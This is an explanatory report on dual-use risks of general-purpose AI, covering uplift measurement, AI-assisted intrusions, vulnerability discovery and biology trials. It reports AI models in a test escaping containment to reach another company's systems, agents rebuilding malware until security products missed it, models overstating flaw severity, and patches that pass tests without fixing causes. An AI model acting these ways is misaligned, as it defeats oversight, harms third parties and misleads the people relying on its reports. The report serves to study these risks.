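# Dual-use risks of general-purpose AI in software, research and physical control

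## What dual use means when one AI system does many jobs

A general-purpose AI system is an AI model, with the software around it, that can do many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each one. Familiar examples are the chatbots and coding assistants that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell. A single product can write and repair software, interpret scientific papers, plan experiments and, once someone connects it to the right equipment, operate a machine. Most people use these abilities for ordinary work, but a few use them to break into computers, watch dissidents or develop weapons.

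Specialists call a tool or piece of knowledge dual-use if it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. An AI system's helpful ability and its harmful one are usually the same ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* gives two examples. A system that helps a researcher analyse a biological dataset may also lower the barriers to harmful experiments, and one that helps defenders find flaws in software may help attackers exploit them faster.

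### From controlled goods to research of concern

*Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) credits the term "dual use" to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which used it in the 1990s to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. Export-control officials now use it for technology with both civilian and military uses. Writers on technology and society apply it more broadly to anything with a good primary purpose and a harmful secondary use that its developers did not intend. This broadest sense fits AI because it is the only one that covers computer crime and political manipulation.

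Export controls rely on lists of restricted items. The Australia Group, a set of governments that coordinate their export rules against chemical and biological weapons, keeps a common list that includes toxins. A simple ban on toxins would not do, because some also have legitimate uses. Several nations pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, but doctors now inject tiny amounts of it for migraine. The CIA stockpiled saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, for assassinations and suicides, but researchers need it to study how nerves signal. Governments can still control shipments of either toxin, because each shipment has a weight, a sender and an address.

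Research is harder to handle because its main product is knowledge. American policy uses "dual-use research of concern" for life-science work whose results someone could directly misapply to do serious harm. The usual example is gain-of-function research, which genetically alters an organism to give it a new or enhanced property. Finding out how a bird virus might adapt to mammals could help doctors recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone create one. Even the researchers may not know which purpose their work serves. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its Claude models, the Soviet Biopreparat weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom assumed they were doing basic or defensive science.

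### What makes a system general-purpose

The EU's AI Act, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" regardless of how its maker sells it, and can be built into many downstream products. It defines a general-purpose AI system as a system based on such a model that can serve a variety of purposes.

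The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses a shorter test. A model or system is general-purpose if it can perform a variety of tasks, rather than being specialised for one function or domain. The report also distinguishes models from systems. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. The general-purpose category includes some robot controllers and some programs that predict the structure of biological molecules, since researchers can adapt these to many tasks as well.

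Lawmakers outside the leading AI powers have mostly overlooked the generality of AI systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of legal and policy texts, counts 27 definitions of "generative AI" and only eight of "general-purpose AI". Most of the definitions describe what a model produces. Singapore's framework, for instance, classifies models by type of output, so it covers a small tool that generates text but not a highly general model that generates no content.

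*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) attributes the generality of language models to how they are trained. The builders of a task-specific system, such as one that scores loan applications, train it on examples of that task with known answers, and they usually start again for a new task. Language models are trained without a particular task in mind. Their builders hide words in an enormous body of text and adjust the model until it fills the gaps well. To do this, the model has to form an internal representation of how words relate, which is also useful for translation, programming, legal drafting and much else.

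Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a finished model. According to Wang and colleagues, people can fine-tune a model without knowing how its builders made it, and without the builders knowing what the fine-tuning is for. This matters a good deal for dual use.

### How one model comes to do different jobs

Software converts the user's text, code or image into a sequence of numbers. The model then computes an output from that sequence, one small piece at a time. The output may be an ordinary answer, code (which is text with a stricter grammar) or a tool call. A tool call is a short, structured request that names a program and supplies its inputs, for example to run a search or open a file.

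A tool call has no effect until the scaffold carries it out. The scaffold is the code and tools around a model that let it act, remember and chain steps together. It runs the program named in the call and returns the result to the model as new input. The model then produces its next output, and the loop continues until the task is finished or someone stops it. An AI model that works through a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results, is called an agent. Many developers add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that reads requests and answers and flags or blocks those that look harmful.

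An agent runs the same loop whatever tools it is connected to. It can assist a programmer through a code editor or do a technician's work through a pipetting robot. Someone could also connect it to operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical plant such as pumps, valves and power equipment, and the same kind of output would then control the flow of water. The model doesn't have to be retrained for each job, although its performance will vary a lot between them.

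A small program produced by this loop can have many uses. Suppose a farmer wants a drone to spray one row of crops and not the next. The satellite readings that locate the drone are noisy, so a program predicts the drone's position from its last position and speed, then takes a weighted average of the prediction and the new reading. If the prediction is 20 metres along the row, the reading is 21, and the prediction has three times the weight, the estimate is 20.25 metres. Engineering students learn this method from textbooks, and a general-purpose AI system can write the code, test it in a simulation and explain it.

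A laboratory robot carrying samples and a missile need much the same program to estimate their position. Position estimation is the navigation part of guidance, navigation and control software, which works out where a vehicle is, where it should go and how to steer it there. Anthropic reports that a weapons group in Yemen had Claude write position estimation code, among other things, for a guided rocket. Requests for this code can look identical whether the use is civilian or military, until someone mentions what the vehicle carries.

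### Why lists and licences fit badly

Officials can control a precision machine tool by specifying it, counting the units, licensing each sale and asking to see where the machine ended up. Smugglers do evade such controls, but they have to get a heavy object across a border, and it can be in only one factory at a time. The position estimator, by contrast, can be copied for free, and the AI system that wrote it has no particular use that officials could put on a control list. Wang and colleagues argue that rules for general-purpose models therefore fall back on technical properties, such as the model's size or the computing power that went into it, which are easy to measure but are poor proxies for harm.

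Boulanin and colleagues take seriously the point that many ordinary goods are also too general to list, and that the world lives with this. ISIS favoured Toyota pick-ups, and soldiers in Ukraine fly DJI camera drones although the company opposes any combat use. But they think AI differs because it reduces the skill that some sophisticated attacks require, lets attackers work at a much larger scale, and might open new ways of doing harm (in one experiment, generative AI designed new toxic molecules). Breadth seems to be another difference, since a general-purpose AI system can write malware and also help with many unrelated tasks, while a pick-up only provides transport.

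Governments have still tried licensing. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. An exporter of machine tools, by contrast, knows which shipments are going abroad. A more precise control is trusted access, which gives sensitive abilities only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked.

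Both approaches assume that the developer keeps the model on computers it controls. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. One such model, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, fits on a USB stick, according to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Bengio and colleagues call open-weight releases irreversible. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but nobody can retrieve the copies people have already saved.

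### Misuse, accidents and AI acting on its own

Misuse means that a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. If someone flies the crop drone at a neighbour's pond on purpose to spray it, that is misuse, but if the drone sprays the pond because it misjudged its position, that is an accident. Boulanin and colleagues also describe structural risk, in which the spread of AI damages a society without any particular culprit, for example when job losses lead to unrest.

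AI that acts against its user's wishes is harder to classify. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that the company believed was isolated, had obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the working systems of another company, Hugging Face. Much of the press wrote that the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski disagree. They argue that the models had been instructed to find complex paths through a computer system and that the people in charge had not reliably enforced any boundary, so the failure was one of containment. Their argument is persuasive about who was responsible, but some worry remains because the models still reached systems that nobody at OpenAI wanted them to reach. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, separate from malicious use. Whether the episode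 was a containment failure or a loss of control, it was not misuse, because nobody set out to harm Hugging Face.

The amount of work the AI does on its own is a poor guide to whether a case counts as misuse. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations. This was still misuse because the operators meant to spy.

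### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the other means available to them. Proof that someone misused a system does not prove that it gave them any uplift. If a library book would have served as well, the uplift is zero, even if the conversation looks alarming.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring uplift as a ratio, U = HAI / H. HAI is how well people perform with the AI system, and H is how well they perform with search engines, documentation and other common tools. They also propose testing the AI system alone, to find out whether the person contributes anything or merely passes on its answer. This test resembles the capability evaluations that developers often run before release to check what a model can do and look for dangerous abilities. A high score on such a test does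 not establish uplift, because users may already be able to do the task without the model, or may fail to get useful help from it.

Suppose 200 people a year attempt some harmful project using search engines and textbooks, and 2 percent of them, or four people, succeed. With an AI system, 3 percent succeed, or six people. The uplift ratio is 3/2, or 1.5. The marginal risk, the harm added beyond what existing tools already allow, is two extra successes a year times the damage each one does. Blaming the AI system for all six successes would overstate its part threefold.

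The same ratio can reflect very different numbers of extra successes. A rise from 40 to 60 percent also gives 1.5, but it means forty extra successes rather than two. If nobody could succeed without AI, H is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a separate warning sign, because people who posed no threat now pose one.

Measured uplift also depends heavily on the baseline. Vaccaro and colleagues compare against conventional tools. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from attackers who make little or no use of AI. Bengio and colleagues, writing about the release of new models, count existing AI models among the alternatives, which can hide a steady rise in risk. If five models come out in turn and each raises the success rate by a fifth over the one before, every developer can truthfully report an uplift of only 1.2. By the fifth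 release, however, the original 2 percent has become almost 5, and four successes a year have become ten. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "boiling frog" problem and proposes setting a tolerable level of total risk first, then measuring each release against it. Marginal risk can also stay low while models improve, if defences improve too.

Good measurements of these risks are scarce. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) judged the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models in areas such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Two years later, Vaccaro and colleagues still found small samples and missing control groups in the uplift studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

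### Anthropic's threat report as a source

Uplift studies estimate what people could do, while much of the public record of what real offenders have tried comes from the threat report that Anthropic published on September 10, 2026. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (here, covertly training another model on Claude's answers). The coverage is uneven, with 37 pages on cyber operations, 18 on conventional weapons and ten on biology. Anthropic chose the cases itself and warns that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found, so readers can't use them to estimate how common misuse is. Its uplift figures also need caution, because it judged the extra harm done with AI by speed,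 scale and depth, after the fact and with no control group. The report uses the word "misuse" loosely, since it does not assert that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. It also withholds the names of their institutions and of the agents they studied, which makes outside checking difficult. Anthropic had commercial interests at stake as well. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) noted that the company was planning a share offering that autumn, and The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* records the AI researcher Yann LeCun's charge, about an earlier Anthropic disclosure, that the company was using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. However, the report also contains a fair amount that a company would rather not advertise, including weapons developers who got past its safeguards and a banned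 operator who was back within days.

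## How coding ability is used in computer attacks

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do things its makers never meant to allow, such as reading other people's files. Programmers fix it with a patch, which is a corrected version of the code, while attackers use it through an exploit, which is code or input that triggers the mistake on purpose. Both have to find the mistake first, and general-purpose AI systems have become very good at this.

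### Why repair and attack need the same skills

Suppose a program opens picture files. Each file includes a number giving the size of its data, and the program sets aside that much memory. If the program never checks that number, someone can make a file that is labelled as containing ten values but contains five hundred, and the extra values will overwrite whatever is next in memory. A programmer can find this flaw by following the number through the code, working out what happens if it is false, and then making such a file to see whether the program crashes. Up to this point, a maintainer (someone who looks after a piece of software) and an attacker do identical work. The maintainer then adds the missing check, while the attacker keeps experimenting until the overwritten memory makes the program do something more useful to them than crash.

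Language models learn to find software vulnerabilities as they learn ordinary programming. General-purpose models can excel at it without being built for it, as deSouza (2026) notes in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark, models found under 20 percent of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Models also find vulnerabilities in real software. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 in the Firefox browser in two weeks, as Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025.

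Attackers search for software flaws in much the same way as Mozilla's engineers. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two computing undergraduates, that had Claude examine security products around the clock. Claude read the code, guessed where it might fail, wrote test code, tried it on copies of the products in the group's own lab and revised it until something worked. In a month, one such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are flaws that attackers can exploit before the maker knows about them. Unlike Mozilla, the group kept its exploits in a private collection, and it also attacked government organisations that used the same kinds of equipment.

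### The stages of an intrusion

Attackers can get into a computer system through a software flaw or by other means. An intrusion usually has several stages, many of them after entry, though attackers skip or repeat some. An AI system can help at every stage, and each kind of help closely resembles ordinary office or engineering work.

| Stage | What the attacker wants | What an AI system contributes | Ordinary work of the same kind |
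|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | To learn which people and systems the target has | Searches public sources and sorts scan results | A company's inventory of its own systems |
| Entry | A first account or machine | Finds flaws, tests stolen passwords, builds deceptive websites | A trial break-in by a hired tester |
| Staying hidden | Access that lasts | Rewrites tools that security products recognise | A check on whether a security product works |
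| Spreading | More powerful accounts and further machines | Reads an unfamiliar network's settings and chooses a next step | Troubleshooting by a network administrator |
| Collection and removal | Copies of useful data | Writes export scripts and organises the results | Backup, or a move to a new database |
| Impact | Money, leverage or damage | Sorts stolen records by resale value | An audit of a company's records |

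Much of the skilled work in a computer attack happens between its stages. After each step, the attacker has to read the output of an unfamiliar system, work out what it means and decide what to try next. An AI agent does the same each time it calls a tool and reads the result. If it does this well enough, its operator no longer needs to understand the target.

### How 832 banned accounts used Claude

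*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) contains the largest public count of what attackers ask a model to do. The three Anthropic investigators studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The sample includes only some of the accounts banned in that year, chosen because the company had enough detail about what each one did.

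The investigators summarised each account's activity and matched the contents to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that security analysts use to classify attacks. The catalogue groups methods, called techniques, under 14 aims, called tactics, such as reconnaissance or evading defences. The summaries yielded 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

Preparation was by far the most common use. Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69 percent) used Claude to develop attack tools, nearly all of them malware. About 65 percent used it to disguise files or code, 56 percent to gather data from a compromised machine, and 55 percent to weaken security software. Far fewer used it for work inside a victim's network, with only 54 (6.5 percent) using it for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others. In the second half of the year, use shifted slightly towards live operations,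 as requests to find out which accounts exist on a system rose 8.9 percent and requests to develop tools fell 12 percent.

Guru and colleagues also gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up the threat that the person poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Security analysts more often multiply such factors, but then a zero for any one of them makes the whole score zero. Someone who had built working malware but not yet attacked anyone would count as no risk. Adding the factors avoids this problem. It also means that the score measures how worrying a case looks and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

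The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the year to 56.1 percent in the second. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and this technique distinguished high-risk accounts better than any other.

Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. The risk score includes skill, so the investigators removed that part before comparing the two, and the correlation was 0.28. The correlation between risk and the number of different techniques an account used was 0.27. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect positive one. Squaring the two correlations gives the share of the variation in risk that each factor accounts for, which is about 8 percent for skill and 7 percent for the number of techniques. The typical account used 16 techniques, a number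 that might have suggested a well-funded team five years earlier.

Every observation fitted somewhere in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which has entries for steps such as scanning a network, stealing a password or copying a database. But the catalogue has no category for an AI system that links those steps into one operation, changes course in response to what it finds, or acts without a person approving each move, which is what set the most dangerous user apart. Anthropic is discussing additions with MITRE.

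### How much the sample can support

The study is good evidence that people used Claude for all 14 tactics, since undetected cases could not change that finding. The preference for preparation over live work also appears too strong to be an accident of which cases were detected, although attackers may prefer other tools for live work or hide it better.

The finding that risk rose is much less certain. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise, and it could in principle explain all of it. Suppose Anthropic catches 200 low-risk accounts in each half-year, along with 100 riskier ones in the first half and, with better monitoring, 250 in the second. The riskier share rises from 33 to 56 percent even though the attackers have not changed. The shift towards live operations makes better detection a less convincing explanation on its own, but nobody can separate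 a real rise in risk from better detection without knowing how many accounts went undetected. For the same reason, the study cannot establish its claim that the number of people using AI in attacks is growing.

The weak correlation with skill may also reflect which attackers were caught. Able attackers may avoid detection, split their work among several accounts or run an open-weight model on their own machines. A sample that misses them contains a narrower range of skill than the real population, which tends to shrink a correlation. Anthropic also designed the risk score, assigned it and decided which accounts had enough detail to include. The study is therefore a useful description of the people Anthropic caught, but a rather weak basis for estimating how dangerous attackers in general have become.

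### From advice to execution

The account with the highest score, 100, belonged to the suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign of November 2025. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Unlike the users of those accounts, its operators had built a scaffold that connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ordinary open-source security-testing tools. Guru and colleagues report that Claude carried out reconnaissance, exploitation, lateral movement and the removal of data, and that it broke into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. A person who asks a chatbot for a script still has to run it, understand the error message and come back, but in this campaign Claude did that work too.

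By 2026 other groups had adopted the arrangement. According to the threat report, one operation was run by a group whose activity fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. Its AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware and, when one did, altered and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. The group stole email from at least eight organisations, a drone maker's proprietary software kit, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority.

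Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders. A new detection rule used to force attackers to spend time building new tools, but automated rebuilding removes much of that delay. The company makes the broader claim more cautiously, writing that "at least in theory" a capable attacker can now get around detections faster than defenders produce them. The case shows the group rebuilding tools to evade detection, but not how often this succeeded. Microsoft gave Anthropic's account some outside support in July 2026, when it described one of the group's methods, which reached targets through hotel Wi-Fi.

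Anthropic suspects that the attackers in the data-extortion cases were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One attacker downloaded 1.8 million distinct Android app files and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in them. Another broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same attacker then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate clients in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, the intruders started with one stolen developer token and gained full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

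These operators often gave Claude a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen key gave access to, and left the details to it. Many didn't understand the systems they were stealing from. AI had apparently increased what they could do, but they were still careless. One exposed the address of a server used in the attacks and several of the keys for running the operation.

The speed of these thefts suggests that AI helped the attackers considerably, but without a control group nobody can say how much. ShinyHunters had carried out large data thefts before, and criminals searched for exposed keys long before they had AI systems to help. The cases are much better evidence of how people and AI divided the work. People chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, while the AI did most of the work in between. An AI-assisted intrusion at a Mexican water utility involved the same kind of work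 close to physical equipment.

Lone attackers can now run such campaigns too. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The activist found an undocumented weakness in the website software WordPress and used it to get into at least four sites. The activist's agents also took about 140,000 records, including users' political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but did not reach it by any route.

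Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, reports that attackers have moved from early experiments to the "industrial-scale application" of generative models. It draws on Google's investigations of break-ins and on activity on its own Gemini models. The same month, Google disclosed the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a criminal group had written the exploit to bypass two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular administration tool, and planned to use it on a large scale.

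Google was highly confident that a model had helped find a software flaw and write the exploit for it. The code had textbook formatting, very detailed help text and a severity score that the model had made up. These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the exploit. The attackers' mistakes probably hindered the exploit, and the flaw was patched after Google reported it to the software's maker.

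By November 2026 Google was describing a shift to autonomous attacks. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) gives that warning and also presents the company's own AI defence product, so Google, like Anthropic, has a commercial interest. The agreement between the two companies is still some evidence, because they watch different models and respond to different break-ins.

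### A record number of known flaws

People other than attackers also search for vulnerabilities. When someone reports one, it can receive an entry in CVE, the international register of known flaws. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for the year by November 13, 2026, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the entries to people searching with AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), which summarises a mid-year forecast, attributes the increase partly to AI-assisted discovery and partly to structural changes in how people report flaws.

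Attackers exploit only a small fraction of the flaws in the register. VulnCheck divides the number of flaws newly seen in real attacks by the number of new entries in the same period, and this ratio has stayed near 1.4 percent during 2026. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) shows that it had fallen from a peak of 2.7 percent in late 2023.

If the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays at 1.4 percent while the total grows from 50,000 to 100,000, the number exploited still doubles from 700 to 1,400. The percentage also lags behind events, because evidence of an attack often surfaces months after the flaw becomes public. For a more timely measure, Garrity counted the flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication. There were about 200 in the first half of 2026, much the same as in earlier periods, even though far more flaws had become public.

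So far, software flaws found with AI have been no more dangerous than others. Attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 percent, of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could trace to AI-assisted discovery. But attackers who exploit published flaws are doing so sooner. The median time from publication to the first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

Google's figures, which use a narrower count, are more worrying. Its analysts found 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*). At that pace, the 2026 total would be about two-thirds higher than the 2025 total. Google attributes the increase mainly to attacks on flaws that already have a patch, rather than to a surge in zero-days.

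A patch can help attackers because it shows where the flaw was. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program, and an AI system can do so quickly. Attackers can then use what they learn against computers whose owners haven't installed the patch. Google suspects that attackers find working from patches easier than discovering new flaws. In February 2026, a flaw that an AI research agent had found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software became public. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days, and five more groups were doing so by the end of the week.

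### Project Glasswing and the shortage of repairs

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source projects access to its Claude Mythos Preview model so they could find flaws before attackers did. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical, and that progress was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them.

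Outsiders can check only the open-source part of the work, which Anthropic (2026) tracks on a public dashboard. On November 2 it listed 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 (94.2 percent) to be real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, more than half of them without that outside review, and had patched 629 flaws.

Only 1.7 percent of all the candidate flaws had been patched, but most candidates had never reached anyone who could fix them. Maintainers had patched 12 percent of the flaws that were actually reported. That was double the share in May, when Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, relayed a count of 1,596 reports and 97 patches. The backlog still grew faster than the repairs, from about 1,500 reported but unpatched flaws to almost 4,500.

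The harshest outside assessment, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts 217 fixes and calls the result a staggering failure. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why this figure is lower than the broader count of 629. The 217 are entries with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, whereas the 629 include every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a patch, even if the maintainer never replied. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes between September and November, while the broader count rose by 208, from 421 to 629. Neither count includes the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly patched in their own products.

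Other parts of the criticism are better supported. The 94.2 percent figure covers only the candidates that outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total, and it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers see no reason to fix. Claude also overstated the severity of its findings. Among those that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

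Each bad report takes up a maintainer's time, and many maintainers are volunteers. KIberblick runs a small scanning service that checks every finding before reporting it. It has sent 120 reports to 15 projects, which have fixed 80 percent. KIberblick has an interest in this comparison, as does VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. The scale is also very small, but the result suggests that careful checking leads to more repairs than volume does. The security writer Bruce Schneier is more suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he found the low patch count "weird", disputed the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures without releasing the details.

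AI systems could also write the patches, but they had been less successful at this. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws, using access programmes for security professionals. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and left the program's behaviour otherwise unchanged. Both models had a low success rate. They often fixed only some of the affected code, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. Six hard cases don't represent all repairs, and both developers have since released stronger models. But repair is difficult in general, because an attacker needs only one route that works and a repair has to close all of them without breaking anything else.

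### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The main argument that AI favors defenders is that they can search for flaws first. A company can examine its own source code, fix flaws before release and give its engineers stronger models than the public can use. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos or Fable models, which have extra safeguards; the attackers in its threat report used less capable models. Garrity thinks that defenders benefit more for now and that the dangers of AI-assisted discovery have been real but modest. Guru and colleagues also expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run.

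The argument that AI favors attackers rests on time. Attackers can use a flaw on the day they find it, while defenders have to confirm it, write a patch, test it and persuade everyone to install it. deSouza expects AI to make code harder to exploit eventually, once developers build these checks into their daily work, but foresees a "critical window of risk" before then. Most of the disagreement is about how long this period will last, which depends more on maintainers and system owners than on the next model.

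The 2026 figures give some support to both sides. Early exploitation has grown more slowly than the number of new flaws, which fits poorly with the most alarming predictions. But Google counted more exploited flaws in eight months than in all of the previous year, and the backlog under Glasswing shows that finding a flaw does not make anyone safer until someone repairs it. For software flaws alone, defenders with money, staff and early access to strong models probably gain the most. A volunteer project with a long queue of reports, or a hospital that installs patches months late, may not gain at all.

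Counts of software flaws also leave out much of what attackers did with Claude. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with a stolen password, key or token, and the Russian-linked group got into email accounts mainly by tricking people during a legitimate sign-in. A patch does little against someone who logs in with a valid key, and the break-in never appears in the register of flaws. Anthropic's cases fit its argument that AI adds more risk by speeding up the whole intrusion than by producing new exploits.

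## How research assistance can serve weapons work and codebreaking

General-purpose AI systems can help with research as well as programming. Some of that research could help people make biological or chemical weapons, or break the encryption that protects bank accounts and private messages. Making weapons takes a laboratory, materials and hands-on skill as well as knowledge, whereas codebreaking requires little besides mathematics and computers. This probably helps explain why AI's most striking results in these two areas so far are in codebreaking.

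### The steps of a research project

Suppose a plant scientist wants to know why one variety of barley tolerates salty soil. The scientist reads the published research and forms a hypothesis, perhaps that a certain gene keeps salt out of the roots. The scientist then designs an experiment, deciding how many plants to grow, how much salt to give them and what to measure. Someone then has to grow the plants, take the measurements, analyse them and write up the result. Many projects also start with a grant application, which has to describe most of this work in advance.

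AI systems can now help with every step of a plant study except growing the plants. In the biology cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, working scientists had Claude search its knowledge of the literature, propose a central hypothesis, plan studies, draw up statistical methods, analyse data and edit their writing. Language models can do these tasks because the inputs and outputs are all text, numbers or code.

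Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that people find hard to put into words. A beginner may read an instruction to wait until the cells look healthy without knowing what healthy cells look like. Obtaining materials is another obstacle, because a biologist needs living samples, equipment and often made-to-order DNA, which some suppliers screen before shipping. In some laboratories, AI systems direct robotic equipment that does part of the handwork, but most biologists still do it themselves.

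### Help for novices and help for experts

A novice trying to repeat known work needs explanations, a plan and help working out what went wrong. The answers already exist, so the main uncertainty is whether the novice can get them from the AI system and put them into practice. An expert attempting something new already has a laboratory, colleagues and tacit knowledge. AI may help the expert do analysis faster, read more widely or come up with a better idea.

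Researchers can measure how much AI helps a novice fairly well because they know in advance what success looks like. Measuring how much it helps an expert is much harder because new research has no known answer to check against. Novices far outnumber experts, but an expert with bad intentions could do much more harm.

Developers have built their safeguards around this distinction. In Anthropic's tests, its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, fell well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. The company therefore designed the safeguards on those models mainly to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic says it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models, and it launched Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of dual-use biology questions.

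### A trial with 153 novices in a laboratory

The largest public trial of novices doing physical laboratory work comes from Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet without AI.

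The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The tasks included measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The judges didn't know which group each sample came from.

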